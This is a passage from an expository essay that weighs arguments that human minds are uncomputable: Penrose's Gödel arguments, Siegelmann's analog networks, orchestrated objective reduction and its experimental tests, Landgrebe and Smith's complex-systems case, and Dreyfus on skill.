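The second argument tries to do without knowledge of any particular method. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, explains why this would help. Suppose an experimenter tells you that machine T computes everything you would assert. You might reply that you are sound, so T must be too, and so G(T) is true. But you can't assert G(T) outright, because you have only the experimenter's word that T is a copy of you. All you know is that G(T) is true *if* you are T. Penrose makes that conditional knowledge do the work:

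1. Suppose that my mathematical ability is exactly captured by a formal system F, or in short that "I am F".
2. My mathematical reasoning is sound, and I know that it is. (This assumes both human soundness and self-knowledge.)
3. So, if I am F, then F is sound. The system F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F", is sound as well.
4. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain everything I can work out from that supposition. (This assumes that reasoning about my own soundness is part of the ability that F captures.)
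6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Penrose's wording of the fourth step. In his book, Penrose presented the case as a conversation between a man called Albert Imperator and an advanced robot. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, describes the conversation as a summary of the surrounding 200 pages.

However, the contradiction may come from the second step and have nothing to do with F. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" also leads to a contradiction. If I knew it, it would be true, and so I would not know it. Therefore I do not know it, which makes it true. But I have now proved it, so I do know it. I reached this contradiction without supposing that I was a machine, using only the principle that whatever I know is true, applied to sentences about my own knowledge. Cheng notes that logicians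 have long known that formal theories of knowledge can become inconsistent in this way.

The logician Peter Koellner therefore examined Penrose's argument within a theory of truth that allows sentences to refer to truth and knowledge but avoids the paradoxes, and found that the argument fails there. Cheng adds that there are many such theories and no agreement on which is best, so this result doesn't prove that the argument fails in all of them.

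Savelyev's 2022 paper gives a more general reason for doubt. Penrose's reasoning turns the description of a machine into a sentence, and a program could carry out each step. It's hard to see how following such steps could show that a person is doing something uncomputable. Savelyev admits that this only suggests there must be an error and doesn't locate it.

### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. He claimed only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or people can never solve certain problems about whole-number solutions to equations, even in principle, or both.

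Let K be the set of all arithmetical statements that an idealised human mind could ever come to know, and assume that they are all true. Suppose that some machine prints exactly the statements in K. By the first theorem, there is a true statement that the machine does not print, so the ideal mind can never know it. Nor can it know the statement's denial, which is false. So if the mind is a machine, there are some questions it can never answer. Gödel thought that no such questions exist and concluded that the mind is not a machine, but he admitted that he had no convincing argument for this.

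Later logicians made the claim precise enough to prove. Cheng describes a system of axioms in which the ideal mind knows every truth of logic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this system. He and Timothy Carlson also worked out which versions of the view that the mind is a machine are compatible with it:

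| Claim | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the ideal mind can know | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mind knows that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind knows to be the one | No (Reinhardt) |

The best account of what Lucas and Penrose found is probably that an ideal mind could be a machine, and could even know that it was a machine, but could not know which one. In Lucas's game, the mechanist always points to a particular machine, and the person can beat that machine only by knowing that it is sound.

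Koellner showed that his own system proves the disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half. He thinks it likely that nobody can ever settle either half. That conclusion depends on his axioms being a fair account of truth and knowledge. The results also concern an ideal mind with unlimited time and memory, whereas an actual mathematician's output is finite and would fit in a lookup table.

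### Two later variants

In 2018 Savelyev tried to reach Penrose's conclusion without Gödel's theorem. A person sits in a room with a fast computer, and an experimenter supplies a program meant to predict how the person and computer together will respond. The person has to print a whole number, and tries to prove the prediction wrong by running the program and adding one to its answer. The program might not finish in time, so much of the proof deals with a race between the person and the computer. Savelyev concludes that a person who behaves this way cannot be both fully computable and sound, where "sound" means making no mistakes about which computation gives the predicted answer.

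If we replaced the person in the room with another program, the theorem would apply in the same way, and the program would turn out to be unsound or to break one of the other conditions. To show that people are different, we would need to know that a person in the room is sound. Savelyev supports this premise by appealing to our conscious experience and the reliability of mathematics. The same premise caused trouble for Lucas.

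Savelyev's 2022 paper draws a weaker conclusion about the mathematics that humanity as a whole would eventually settle on. If that body of mathematics includes Peano arithmetic and is 1-consistent, then either some process in the brain is uncomputable or there is a true arithmetical statement that humanity will never prove. This is a sharper form of Gödel's disjunction but, like the original, it doesn't establish which half is true.

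The computer scientist Winston Ewert draws a different conclusion from the halting problem. According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, he accepts that human thinking is computational but argues that an algorithm can only create algorithms less sophisticated than itself. If he is right, AI could never surpass the people who made it, and human minds must have come from a greater intelligence.

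The halting problem doesn't support Ewert's claim. It limits what a program can determine about other programs, not which programs it can write. A program a few lines long can print every possible program in order of length, and it will eventually print some far more sophisticated than itself. It could not identify which ones those were, but a program that tests its candidates or learns from data can make some progress on identifying them. Ewert's claim does resemble a theorem that a program with no input cannot produce a single output whose shortest description is much longer than the program. But AI systems have plenty of input, and so did evolution.

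### What would mathematics by machines show?

Gödel thought the mind surpasses machines, but he still saw a large possible role for them in mathematics. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, quoted by Aaronson, he wrote that a fast enough method of finding proofs would let machines replace all of a mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

A program that proves an important new theorem is a counterexample to the claim that machines cannot do research mathematics. It doesn't matter how the program found the proof, as long as the proof is correct. If the proof is written in a formal language, another program can check every line. Each such success also makes it less plausible that finding proofs requires an ability that programs lack.

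Lucas, however, claimed that no single machine could simulate every piece of mental behaviour, not that machines could not prove difficult theorems. He expected that people would one day be able to build a machine to simulate any particular piece, and that machines would outdo people at some of them. He compared this to the fact that for every number there is a larger one, although no number is larger than all the others. A machine could solve every problem on a list of a thousand and still have a Gödel sentence that it could not prove. A proof from the standard axioms is by definition one that a formal system can produce, so it cannot show whether the machine can go beyond that system.

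Mathematicians can derive nearly all published mathematics from the standard axioms of set theory, so their success at proving theorems does not show that they can do anything uncomputable.

Choosing new axioms would be a better test. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) distinguishes deciding what to assume from proving things on those assumptions. The argument from Gödel assumes that a machine can do only the second. People choose their assumptions by fallible judgement, without following an exact set of rules, and according to the paper there is no apparent reason why a machine could not do the same. If a program proposed new axioms and gave reasons that mathematicians came to accept, it would be doing what Gödel thought most distinctive of the human mind.

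Even if a program gave right answers and good reasons for them, someone could still say that it lacks insight into why its axioms are true. Success by machines counts against Penrose's view that a computer is absurdly unlikely to get everything right without understanding, but not against the claim that insight is more than giving right answers and good reasons. Gödel's theorem does not support that claim either, because it is only about which statements a system can prove.

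## Could the brain use physics that no computer can simulate?

If the brain depends on a physical process that no program can reproduce, no computer, however fast, can simulate a brain. Nobody has found such a process in nature, but two proposals are detailed enough to examine. One relies on quantities with infinitely many exact digits, and the other on an unknown law of gravity and quantum mechanics.

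### What would count as uncomputable physics?

A physical process is uncomputable if no program can calculate its outcome, or the probability of each possible outcome, to whatever accuracy we ask for. A machine that used such a process to compute something no Turing machine can would be a hypercomputer. Deutsch's hypothetical device for telling whether any given program will ever stop would be an example.

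A process can be hard to predict and still be computable. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks because small measurement errors grow, but better measurements and more computing would extend them. Random processes can be simulated too. A program with a supply of random numbers can imitate radioactive decay with the right probabilities, even though no program can predict when a particular atom will decay. Random numbers don't let a program compute any new functions. If most sequences of random choices lead to the right answer, a program without random numbers can try every sequence and take the majority answer.

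Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't put the brain beyond computation, because a quantum computer computes only the functions that a Turing machine can, as Deutsch showed. A list of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers describes the state of n quantum memory units, and each step of the computation changes the list by a known rule. An ordinary computer can store the list and apply the rule. With 50 units the list has about 10<sup>15</sup> entries, and with 300 it has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. If the brain were a quantum computer, simulating it might take far too long, but it would still be possible in principle.

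Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, list "beyond Turing computability" and "quantum properties" as separate objections to conscious computers. Some quantum theories of the brain involve only the second. The physicist Matthew Fisher, for example, suggested that phosphorus nuclei inside small clusters of calcium phosphate could become entangled. Their states would then be correlated in a way that classical physics does not allow, and this could make distant neurons fire together. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe an experiment on anaesthetised mice that compared two forms of calcium, only one of which has a magnetic nucleus. The two had much the same effect, which counts against Fisher's idea. Even if he is right, a program could simulate his mechanism given enough time, because it uses ordinary quantum mechanics.

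### Exact real numbers

In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied idealised neural networks whose units feed their outputs back in as inputs, so that the network can run for as many steps as it needs. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) summarises how the power of these networks depends on their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection:

| Weights | What the network can compute |
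|---|---|
| Whole numbers | What a finite automaton can (a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape) |
| Fractions | What a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers, used exactly | More than a Turing machine can |

The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. Suppose we number all programs, and one weight is the number between 0 and 1 whose nth decimal digit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. This is a definite number, although no program can print all its digits. A network could multiply the number by ten, which moves the first digit in front of the decimal point, read that digit, subtract it, and start again. After n rounds it would know whether the nth program stops. (The actual proofs use a more careful coding, but the principle is the same.)

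A single weight could hold the answers to any other yes-or-no problem in the same way. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs of n binary digits, so the network might have to read about 2<sup>n</sup> digits to reach the right one. This fits the proof in *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) that the networks can solve any yes-or-no problem in exponential time. In polynomial time they can still solve some problems that no Turing machine can, but they probably cannot solve NP-hard problems.

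The weight is essentially an infinite lookup table, and some process has to supply the right digits. If an ordinary program can generate them, the network can do nothing that a Turing machine can't. Random digits would be uncomputable but almost certainly useless for the halting problem, because they would be unrelated to it. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes work on grading the networks' extra power by the complexity of their weights. Nobody has suggested how evolution or learning could give a neuron a weight that encodes the answers to an uncomputable problem.

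Siegelmann (1995), in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, conjectured that a chaotic system with the same power describes natural physical phenomena. But physical systems are noisy, and each multiplication by ten in the example also multiplies any error by ten. An error of one part in a million makes the digits meaningless after about six rounds. To read the hundredth digit, the network would need a quantity accurate to one part in 10<sup>100</sup>.

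Maass and Orponen (1996) proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata. Their model covers noisy neural networks, including networks of spiking neurons. In *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, Siegelmann herself, with Ben-Hur and Roitershtein, later found general conditions under which noisy systems have this limit. Maass and Orponen's theorem removes the reason for thinking that continuous quantities would take a brain beyond a Turing machine. It doesn't make a brain weaker than a laptop, which is also strictly a finite automaton because its memory is fixed.

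UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, a page about Siegelmann's work, suggests a way around this. The real number need not appear explicitly, because any process it affects might be uncomputable. For example, a neuron might fire with a fixed probability whose digits encode the halting problem, and counting how often it fired would gradually reveal them. But each extra decimal digit takes about a hundred times as many trials, so ten digits would take around 10<sup>20</sup>. At a thousand trials a second, that would take some three billion years, and the probability would have to stay exactly the same throughout. Once the ten digits were known, an ordinary program could include them.

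### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

Penrose had concluded from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is uncomputable, so he needed an uncomputable physical process. He looked for one in an unsettled part of quantum mechanics. A quantum system that nobody is measuring can be in a superposition, such as being in two places at once, and it changes according to an equation that a computer can solve. When someone measures it, the superposition appears to collapse at random into one definite state. Physicists still disagree about what collapse is, or whether it really happens.

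Penrose proposed that gravity causes collapse as a real process, with or without a measurement. An object in two places at once would curve space and time in two ways at once. He argued that this superposition is unstable and lasts about τ = ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of mass. Heavier objects would therefore collapse sooner.

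With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he located this process in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. The tubes are made of units of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between shapes. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulins enter a shared superposition of shapes, carry out a quantum computation, and collapse together in a moment of conscious experience. Ma and Wang report that the original version had a collapse every 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, which required about 20 billion tubulins in superposition. A later version has ten million collapses a second, so the superposition needs to last only 10<sup>-7</sup> seconds, but it has to include about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins.

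The theory makes four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Superpositions of this kind exist in the microtubules of living neurons.
2. They last long enough for gravity to collapse them.
3. They affect thought and consciousness.
4. Gravity collapses them in a way that no program can simulate.

Even if the first three claims are true, an ordinary computer might still be able to simulate the brain, so the case against software depends on the fourth.

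### Do the superpositions exist, and do they last?

Researchers have found quantum effects in microtubules, mostly outside living brains. When they shine light on microtubules in solution, the absorbed energy passes between molecules of the amino acid tryptophan, and the distance it travels is hard to explain with classical models. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, which is sympathetic to the theory, reports that the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres, and that two anaesthetics shorten this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one pair of tubulin units, and the theory needs a superposition of mass across billions of them. Ma and Wang are unsure whether the laboratory findings apply to the intact brain.

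A superposition lasts longer the better it is isolated from its surroundings. If a water molecule bounces off an object that is in two places at once, the molecule carries away information about where the object is, and the object then behaves as if it were in one place or the other. Physicists call this decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly it would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million ions in two places at once. He calculated that collisions and nearby charges would destroy that superposition in 10<sup>-20</sup> to 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds. For microtubules, he got 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds. Speech, thought and movement take much longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second.

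Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that nobody had proposed superpositions of firing neurons, and that Tegmark had modelled the wrong thing in microtubules. He had assumed an electrical disturbance in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart. Their theory requires atomic nuclei to move only about the width of a nucleus, which is roughly ten million times less. They also treated tubulin's charge differently and pointed out that Tegmark's formula implausibly makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures. Their corrected estimate of how long a superposition lasts was 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds. They raised this to 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> seconds by assuming that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the microtubules.

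The reply seems right that Tegmark's figure for microtubules doesn't apply to the theory as its supporters state it. But without the shielding, the corrected time is still at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the theory originally required. It is long enough for the later version, but that version needs a far larger superposition. The estimates also depend heavily on the model. *Quantum Models of Mind*, published in 2004, gives 10<sup>-9</sup> seconds on one set of assumptions and 10<sup>-16</sup> on another. These times are all calculated, and no experiment on a living neuron has detected the superposition of tubulin shapes that the theory needs.

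Tegmark also argued that any quantum process in the brain, however well isolated, would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This rules out a lasting superposition of whole thoughts, but not a process that runs in isolation and then passes on its result, as a quantum computer does.

### Do microtubules affect consciousness?

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay it. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They gave each rat the anaesthetic isoflurane repeatedly, before and after an injection of epothilone B, and timed how long the rat took to stop turning itself over when placed on its back. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug. After the drug, the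 rats took 69 seconds longer on average (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer.

The main weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, and Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance might explain up to 40 of the 69 seconds, though they thought this was probably too high. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole effect was 12.8 to 43 seconds, so tolerance of 40 seconds could explain all of it. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer after about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia. A better test would be to give the drug to some rats and a placebo to others on the same schedule. Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the effect with different microtubule drugs, but they want larger, preregistered studies from independent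 laboratories.

Even a solid result would not show that quantum states are involved. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, so disrupting the microtubules could impair signalling through ordinary chemistry, and Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with classical theories of consciousness. Isoflurane also has better-established targets. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* gives the standard account, that isoflurane acts mainly by strengthening the GABA-A receptors that inhibit neurons.

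### Does gravity cause collapse?

Physicists could test Penrose's formula directly by putting a heavy enough object into a superposition and measuring how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and others proposed using a mirror of about 10<sup>-12</sup> kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within about 2 to 13 milliseconds. Nobody has done this. The heaviest molecules that physicists had put in two clearly separate places at once by 2021 were roughly a hundred billion times lighter than the mirror.

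In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for a side effect of collapse instead. If collapses happen at random, they should constantly give particles tiny pushes, and charged particles emit radiation when pushed. The team ran a germanium detector for about 62 days in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain blocks most cosmic rays. The predicted amount of radiation is proportional to 1/R<sub>0</sub><sup>3</sup>, where R<sub>0</sub> is the distance over which the mass of a nucleus is spread out. Penrose's approach gives an R<sub>0</sub> of about 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> metres for germanium, and with that value the team's formula predicts about 144,000 events in addition to the background. The detector recorded 576 events in total, and the team expected 506 from known background sources. They concluded that R<sub>0</sub>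 is at least 5.4 × 10<sup>-11</sup> metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

That rules out one version of gravity-related collapse, but not Penrose's formula. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, some of whom were on the original team, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) that the predicted radiation comes from equations by the physicist Lajos Diósi. Diósi had independently reached a similar formula for the lifetime and also described how collapse unfolds. Penrose has not described this, so his argument alone predicts no radiation, and the experiment did not test his formula. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, has since raised the minimum R<sub>0</sub> to 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> metres, but this limit also applies only to equations like Diósi's.

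### Is collapse uncomputable?

No experiment has tested this claim. In Diósi's equations, collapses are random, with probabilities that a program can calculate. Finding the radiation they predict would therefore have supported gravity-related collapse without showing that anything is uncomputable. Penrose has not said what law collapse follows, so there is no uncomputable prediction to check.

Such a law would also have to change what brains do. If collapses followed the usual quantum probabilities, a simulation could choose their outcomes at random and still behave as the person might have. For uncomputability to make a difference, the outcomes would have to depart from those probabilities in some pattern that neurons could use. Physicists have no evidence for this yet, though they might find some, perhaps by testing a device like Deutsch's.

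If researchers found uncomputable physics in the brain, engineers could try to build machines that use it. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* already suggests powering human-level AI with "noncomputable physics". Such a machine might match a person in every respect, but it would not be software on an ordinary computer, because it would need a physical component that no program could simulate.

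## Are living minds too open-ended to model?

Even if the brain obeys ordinary, computable physics, we might never work out what to program. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could run an adequate model of a mind, but they deny that anyone will ever get such a model. Others have argued that living things keep finding possibilities no programmer could have listed, or that nobody can write down everyday skill as rules.

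### Two kinds of complexity

People use "complexity theory" for two unrelated subjects. Computational complexity, described earlier, is about the time and memory needed to solve problems. The theory of complex systems is about things like weather, economies and organisms, which have many interacting parts and no stable set of possible states.

*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, by the philosopher Simon (2024), summarises seven features of complex systems listed in Landgrebe and Smith's book. A complex system gains and loses parts over time, and the parts play different roles that can change. Several physical forces act on it at once. Energy from outside keeps it from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so small differences grow into large ones, and it is "non-ergodic" (explained below). Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex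 systems with "logic systems", which behave in ways that equations can capture. They count even a translation program with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers as a logic system, because it is complicated but not complex.

A system can be complex in one sense and simple in the other. The digit-reading network described earlier is chaotic, because any error grows tenfold at every step, but each step takes only simple arithmetic. A giant Sudoku has fixed rules and does not change over time, yet solving it seems to take exponentially many steps.

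Rapaport mixes the two senses in his review of the book. He quotes a passage saying that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality", and he takes this to suggest that complete models of complex systems are in NP. But the passage is about how fast errors grow, not how many steps a computer needs. Being in NP also wouldn't make the models hard to compute, since NP includes all the easy problems. Landgrebe and Smith say their argument is not about computing speed or hardware, so it doesn't depend on whether P and NP differ.

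### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Leaving out some steps, the argument in the book goes roughly like this:

1. A computer runs algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To build human-level AI, engineers would need a model that predicts how the human brain and nervous system behave.
3. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, and nobody can adequately model a complex system.
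4. So nobody can build human-level AI.

Much of the support for step 3 comes from the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if averaging one case over a long enough time gives the same result as averaging all possible cases at one moment. In symbols, (1/T)∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt approaches E[X] as T grows, where X(t) is the quantity we measure at time t and E[X] is its average over all cases. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over a long time, one molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so the positions it passes through are spread the same way as the positions of all the molecules at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith say heating or shaking the bottle destroys this match.

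They take a second example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps playing will win about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

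The gap between the two averages grows quickly. If everyone starts with £100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 52 pence. Roughly one player in seven is ahead at that point, and after 1,000 rounds only about one in 7,000 is. The average grows only because a few players make huge fortunes.

### From the gamble to training data

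A machine-learning system adjusts itself to make few errors on its training examples. We can expect it to do equally well on new cases if they come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases will always come from a different distribution. If so, a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee a low error rate on new cases, and they conclude that no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

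The gamble doesn't support this conclusion, because its odds and multipliers never change. A very short program can model it exactly, and a program given data from a few hundred rounds could infer the rules and warn people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. So the argument has to rest on the claim that human behaviour lacks recurring patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't show. They also accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax, so some of the patterns do recur. We would have to investigate how much of the rest of intelligence depends on recurring patterns.

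The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of driving well in Naples, but much of what they learned will still apply. The book argues that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport answers that people manage to hold conversations, and he sees no reason an AI couldn't. Children start joining in conversations after hearing only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

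Landgrebe and Smith say that people can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But people do have some preparation, because they have learned from their own past and inherited brains and bodies that evolution shaped over a much longer one. If no amount of past experience could prepare anything for a non-ergodic future, evolution couldn't have prepared us either. Evolution did produce creatures that cope, so the past must contain a good deal of usable information about the future.

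They could reply that people cope because they are complex systems themselves, while computers are not. But that doesn't explain how being complex helps. Simon points out that a hurricane is also complex and chaotic, and that this isn't enough for it to do well or last long.

### Predicting a person or matching one

Step 2 also seems doubtful. Rapaport asks why an AI would need a model that predicts people when an imperfect model might let it talk and act as well as they do. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which the book says need the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Human drivers have nothing like that reliability. If automated cars caused fewer serious accidents than people, they would be better drivers by an obvious measure, even if some of their accidents were of new kinds.

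Simon distinguishes reproducing a particular brain from producing something with the same kind of intelligence. Meteorologists can't say which houses a hurricane will hit next week, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, a program might be unable to predict what one person will choose in a hard decision, yet make decisions as sensibly as people do. He also compares artificial intelligence to the drum machines of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though the machines couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

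Landgrebe and Smith's definition of human-level AI supports Simon here. It includes any system that copes with the problems in our surroundings about as well as people do, and such a system wouldn't have to predict anyone. They also accept that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays better than people, though they deny that it is intelligent. AlphaGo doesn't have to predict which move a particular champion would choose, so it shows that a program can match an ability without a predictive model of the people who have it. This doesn't mean a program could cope with the world, which is much more varied than a Go board.

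Simon also reconstructs a second argument from Landgrebe and Smith's work: people cope with complex systems, a computer could do so only by modelling them adequately, and no computer can do that, so the brain is not a computer. He replies that people don't master complex systems either, and mostly cope by using rules of thumb, which programs can use too. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never made this argument and agreed that it has the flaw Simon found, which leaves them relying on the claim that nobody can model the person.

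In their reply to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith denied that their argument requires a perfect copy of the mind. They said we don't understand how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, and so have no idea how to reproduce its intelligence "at any level of exactness". This seems to go too far, since they accept partial models of language. Partial models can be very good. Simon notes that no known formula gives the exact paths of several bodies attracting one another, but NASA still hit an asteroid 160 metres wide from some seven million miles away. Approximations don't always work, as weather forecasts for next month show. But to rule out human-level AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every possible approximation of intelligence falls short of what people can do.

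### What kind of impossibility is this?

Rapaport points out that the claim that nobody can model complex systems could mean either that nobody currently knows how or that no method could ever exist. The book says it means the second, mathematical impossibility, and gives the halting problem as an example. Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable covers every possible program, but Rapaport finds that the book mostly shows why known methods fail. The book accepts that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but says leading figures have ruled out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport reports that these figures are the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whose opinion carries some weight but isn't a proof.

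He also quotes a textbook on complex systems, cited in the book, as saying that such systems are "algorithmic" and that we can understand them. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the textbook means processes in nature, not in computers, and that these processes follow laws we are unable to work out. If so, the textbook doesn't contradict them, but someone might still find a useful approximation to those laws.

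In their 2026 essay, they say they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models a complex system as a whole, even with the help of learning algorithms. They also predict that machines will fail on tests built from sequences of symbols absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already wrong, because almost any new paragraph is such a sequence and language models often respond sensibly to one. They must mean situations that are new in some deeper way. That prediction is worth testing, but the test needs a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on what machines get wrong.

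### Finding new uses for things

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes a related argument about "affordances", the opportunities and obstacles that something with goals meets in its surroundings. A step lets someone climb, while a locked door keeps them out. People constantly find new affordances by improvising. Someone might plug a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and hold it there with duct tape.

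The argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. A program can only deduce consequences from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. So no program can find a truly new use.

Roli and colleagues illustrate this with an engine block, which can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack (with the bottles in its cylinders) or a tool for cracking coconuts. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight can't infer from this that it will crack a coconut. They conclude that some behaviour of living things is not computable.

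The second step is plausible, but instead of relying on a list of uses, a program could represent objects' shapes, weights and hardness, then simulate what happens when one hits another. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce the coconut trick from the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that such corners break brittle things. They say this wouldn't count as discovering anything new, because the answer was already implicit in what the program started with. By that standard, a person who knows the same facts about corners and coconuts doesn't discover anything new either.

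They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways but only as their shapes allow. Someone with tape and a cutter can ignore those limits. But a fixed set of parts can still describe things nobody has thought of. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers from a fixed range, and there is such a grid for every object anyone will ever invent. Nobody could list all the inventions in advance, but a program can still represent one when it appears.

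The harder problem is finding the right possibility among so many. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to use. It could try random movements, but it would need some way to know that bumping into something hard and sharp matters while moving to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps and there is no sign of progress until the last one, the robot would need luck to find it. This is a good reason to expect the search to be slow, but it doesn't show that the task is uncomputable, and animals face the same search. Roli and colleagues say that Caledonian crows solve such problems in several steps, but they don't explain how the crows avoid relying on luck.

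They consider the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They answer that designers still choose the data and the measure of success, so the program never chooses its own goal. This may be true of current training methods, but the robot already had a goal and needed only a new way to reach it.

Roli and colleagues' deeper claim is that programs can't want anything. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for it, and this gives it goals of its own. Jaeger (2023) develops this contrast between self-manufacturing organisms and algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism also acts from its own history. A critic in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that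 language models also have a history, in the numbers they learned in training and the text they are currently working on. The critic seems right about memory, though this doesn't show that a language model keeps itself alive. However, Roli and colleagues haven't shown that a system must do so to solve new problems.

They also acknowledge that if no experiment could tell a sophisticated program from an organism with real goals, their argument may have no practical importance. They still prefer their account because they think it explains more about living things. But an account of what makes organisms different can be correct without limiting what programs can do. They also leave open the possibility of building robots from living cells, so even on their view the obstacle applies to algorithms, not to everything people might make.

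### Skill and written rules

Dreyfus made his case when almost all AI programs followed rules that people had written. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that only two could be programmed. He wrote that progress in the other two would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

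He distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A beginner may work through a problem one fact at a time, but an expert usually just sees what to do. Dreyfus (1992) uses as an epigraph Pascal's remark that the mind does this "tacitly, naturally, and without technical rules". On Dreyfus's view, skill depends on a background of practice and familiarity with the world. We can't turn the background into a list of facts because we would need more background to know when each fact matters. (This is close to what AI researchers call the frame problem.)

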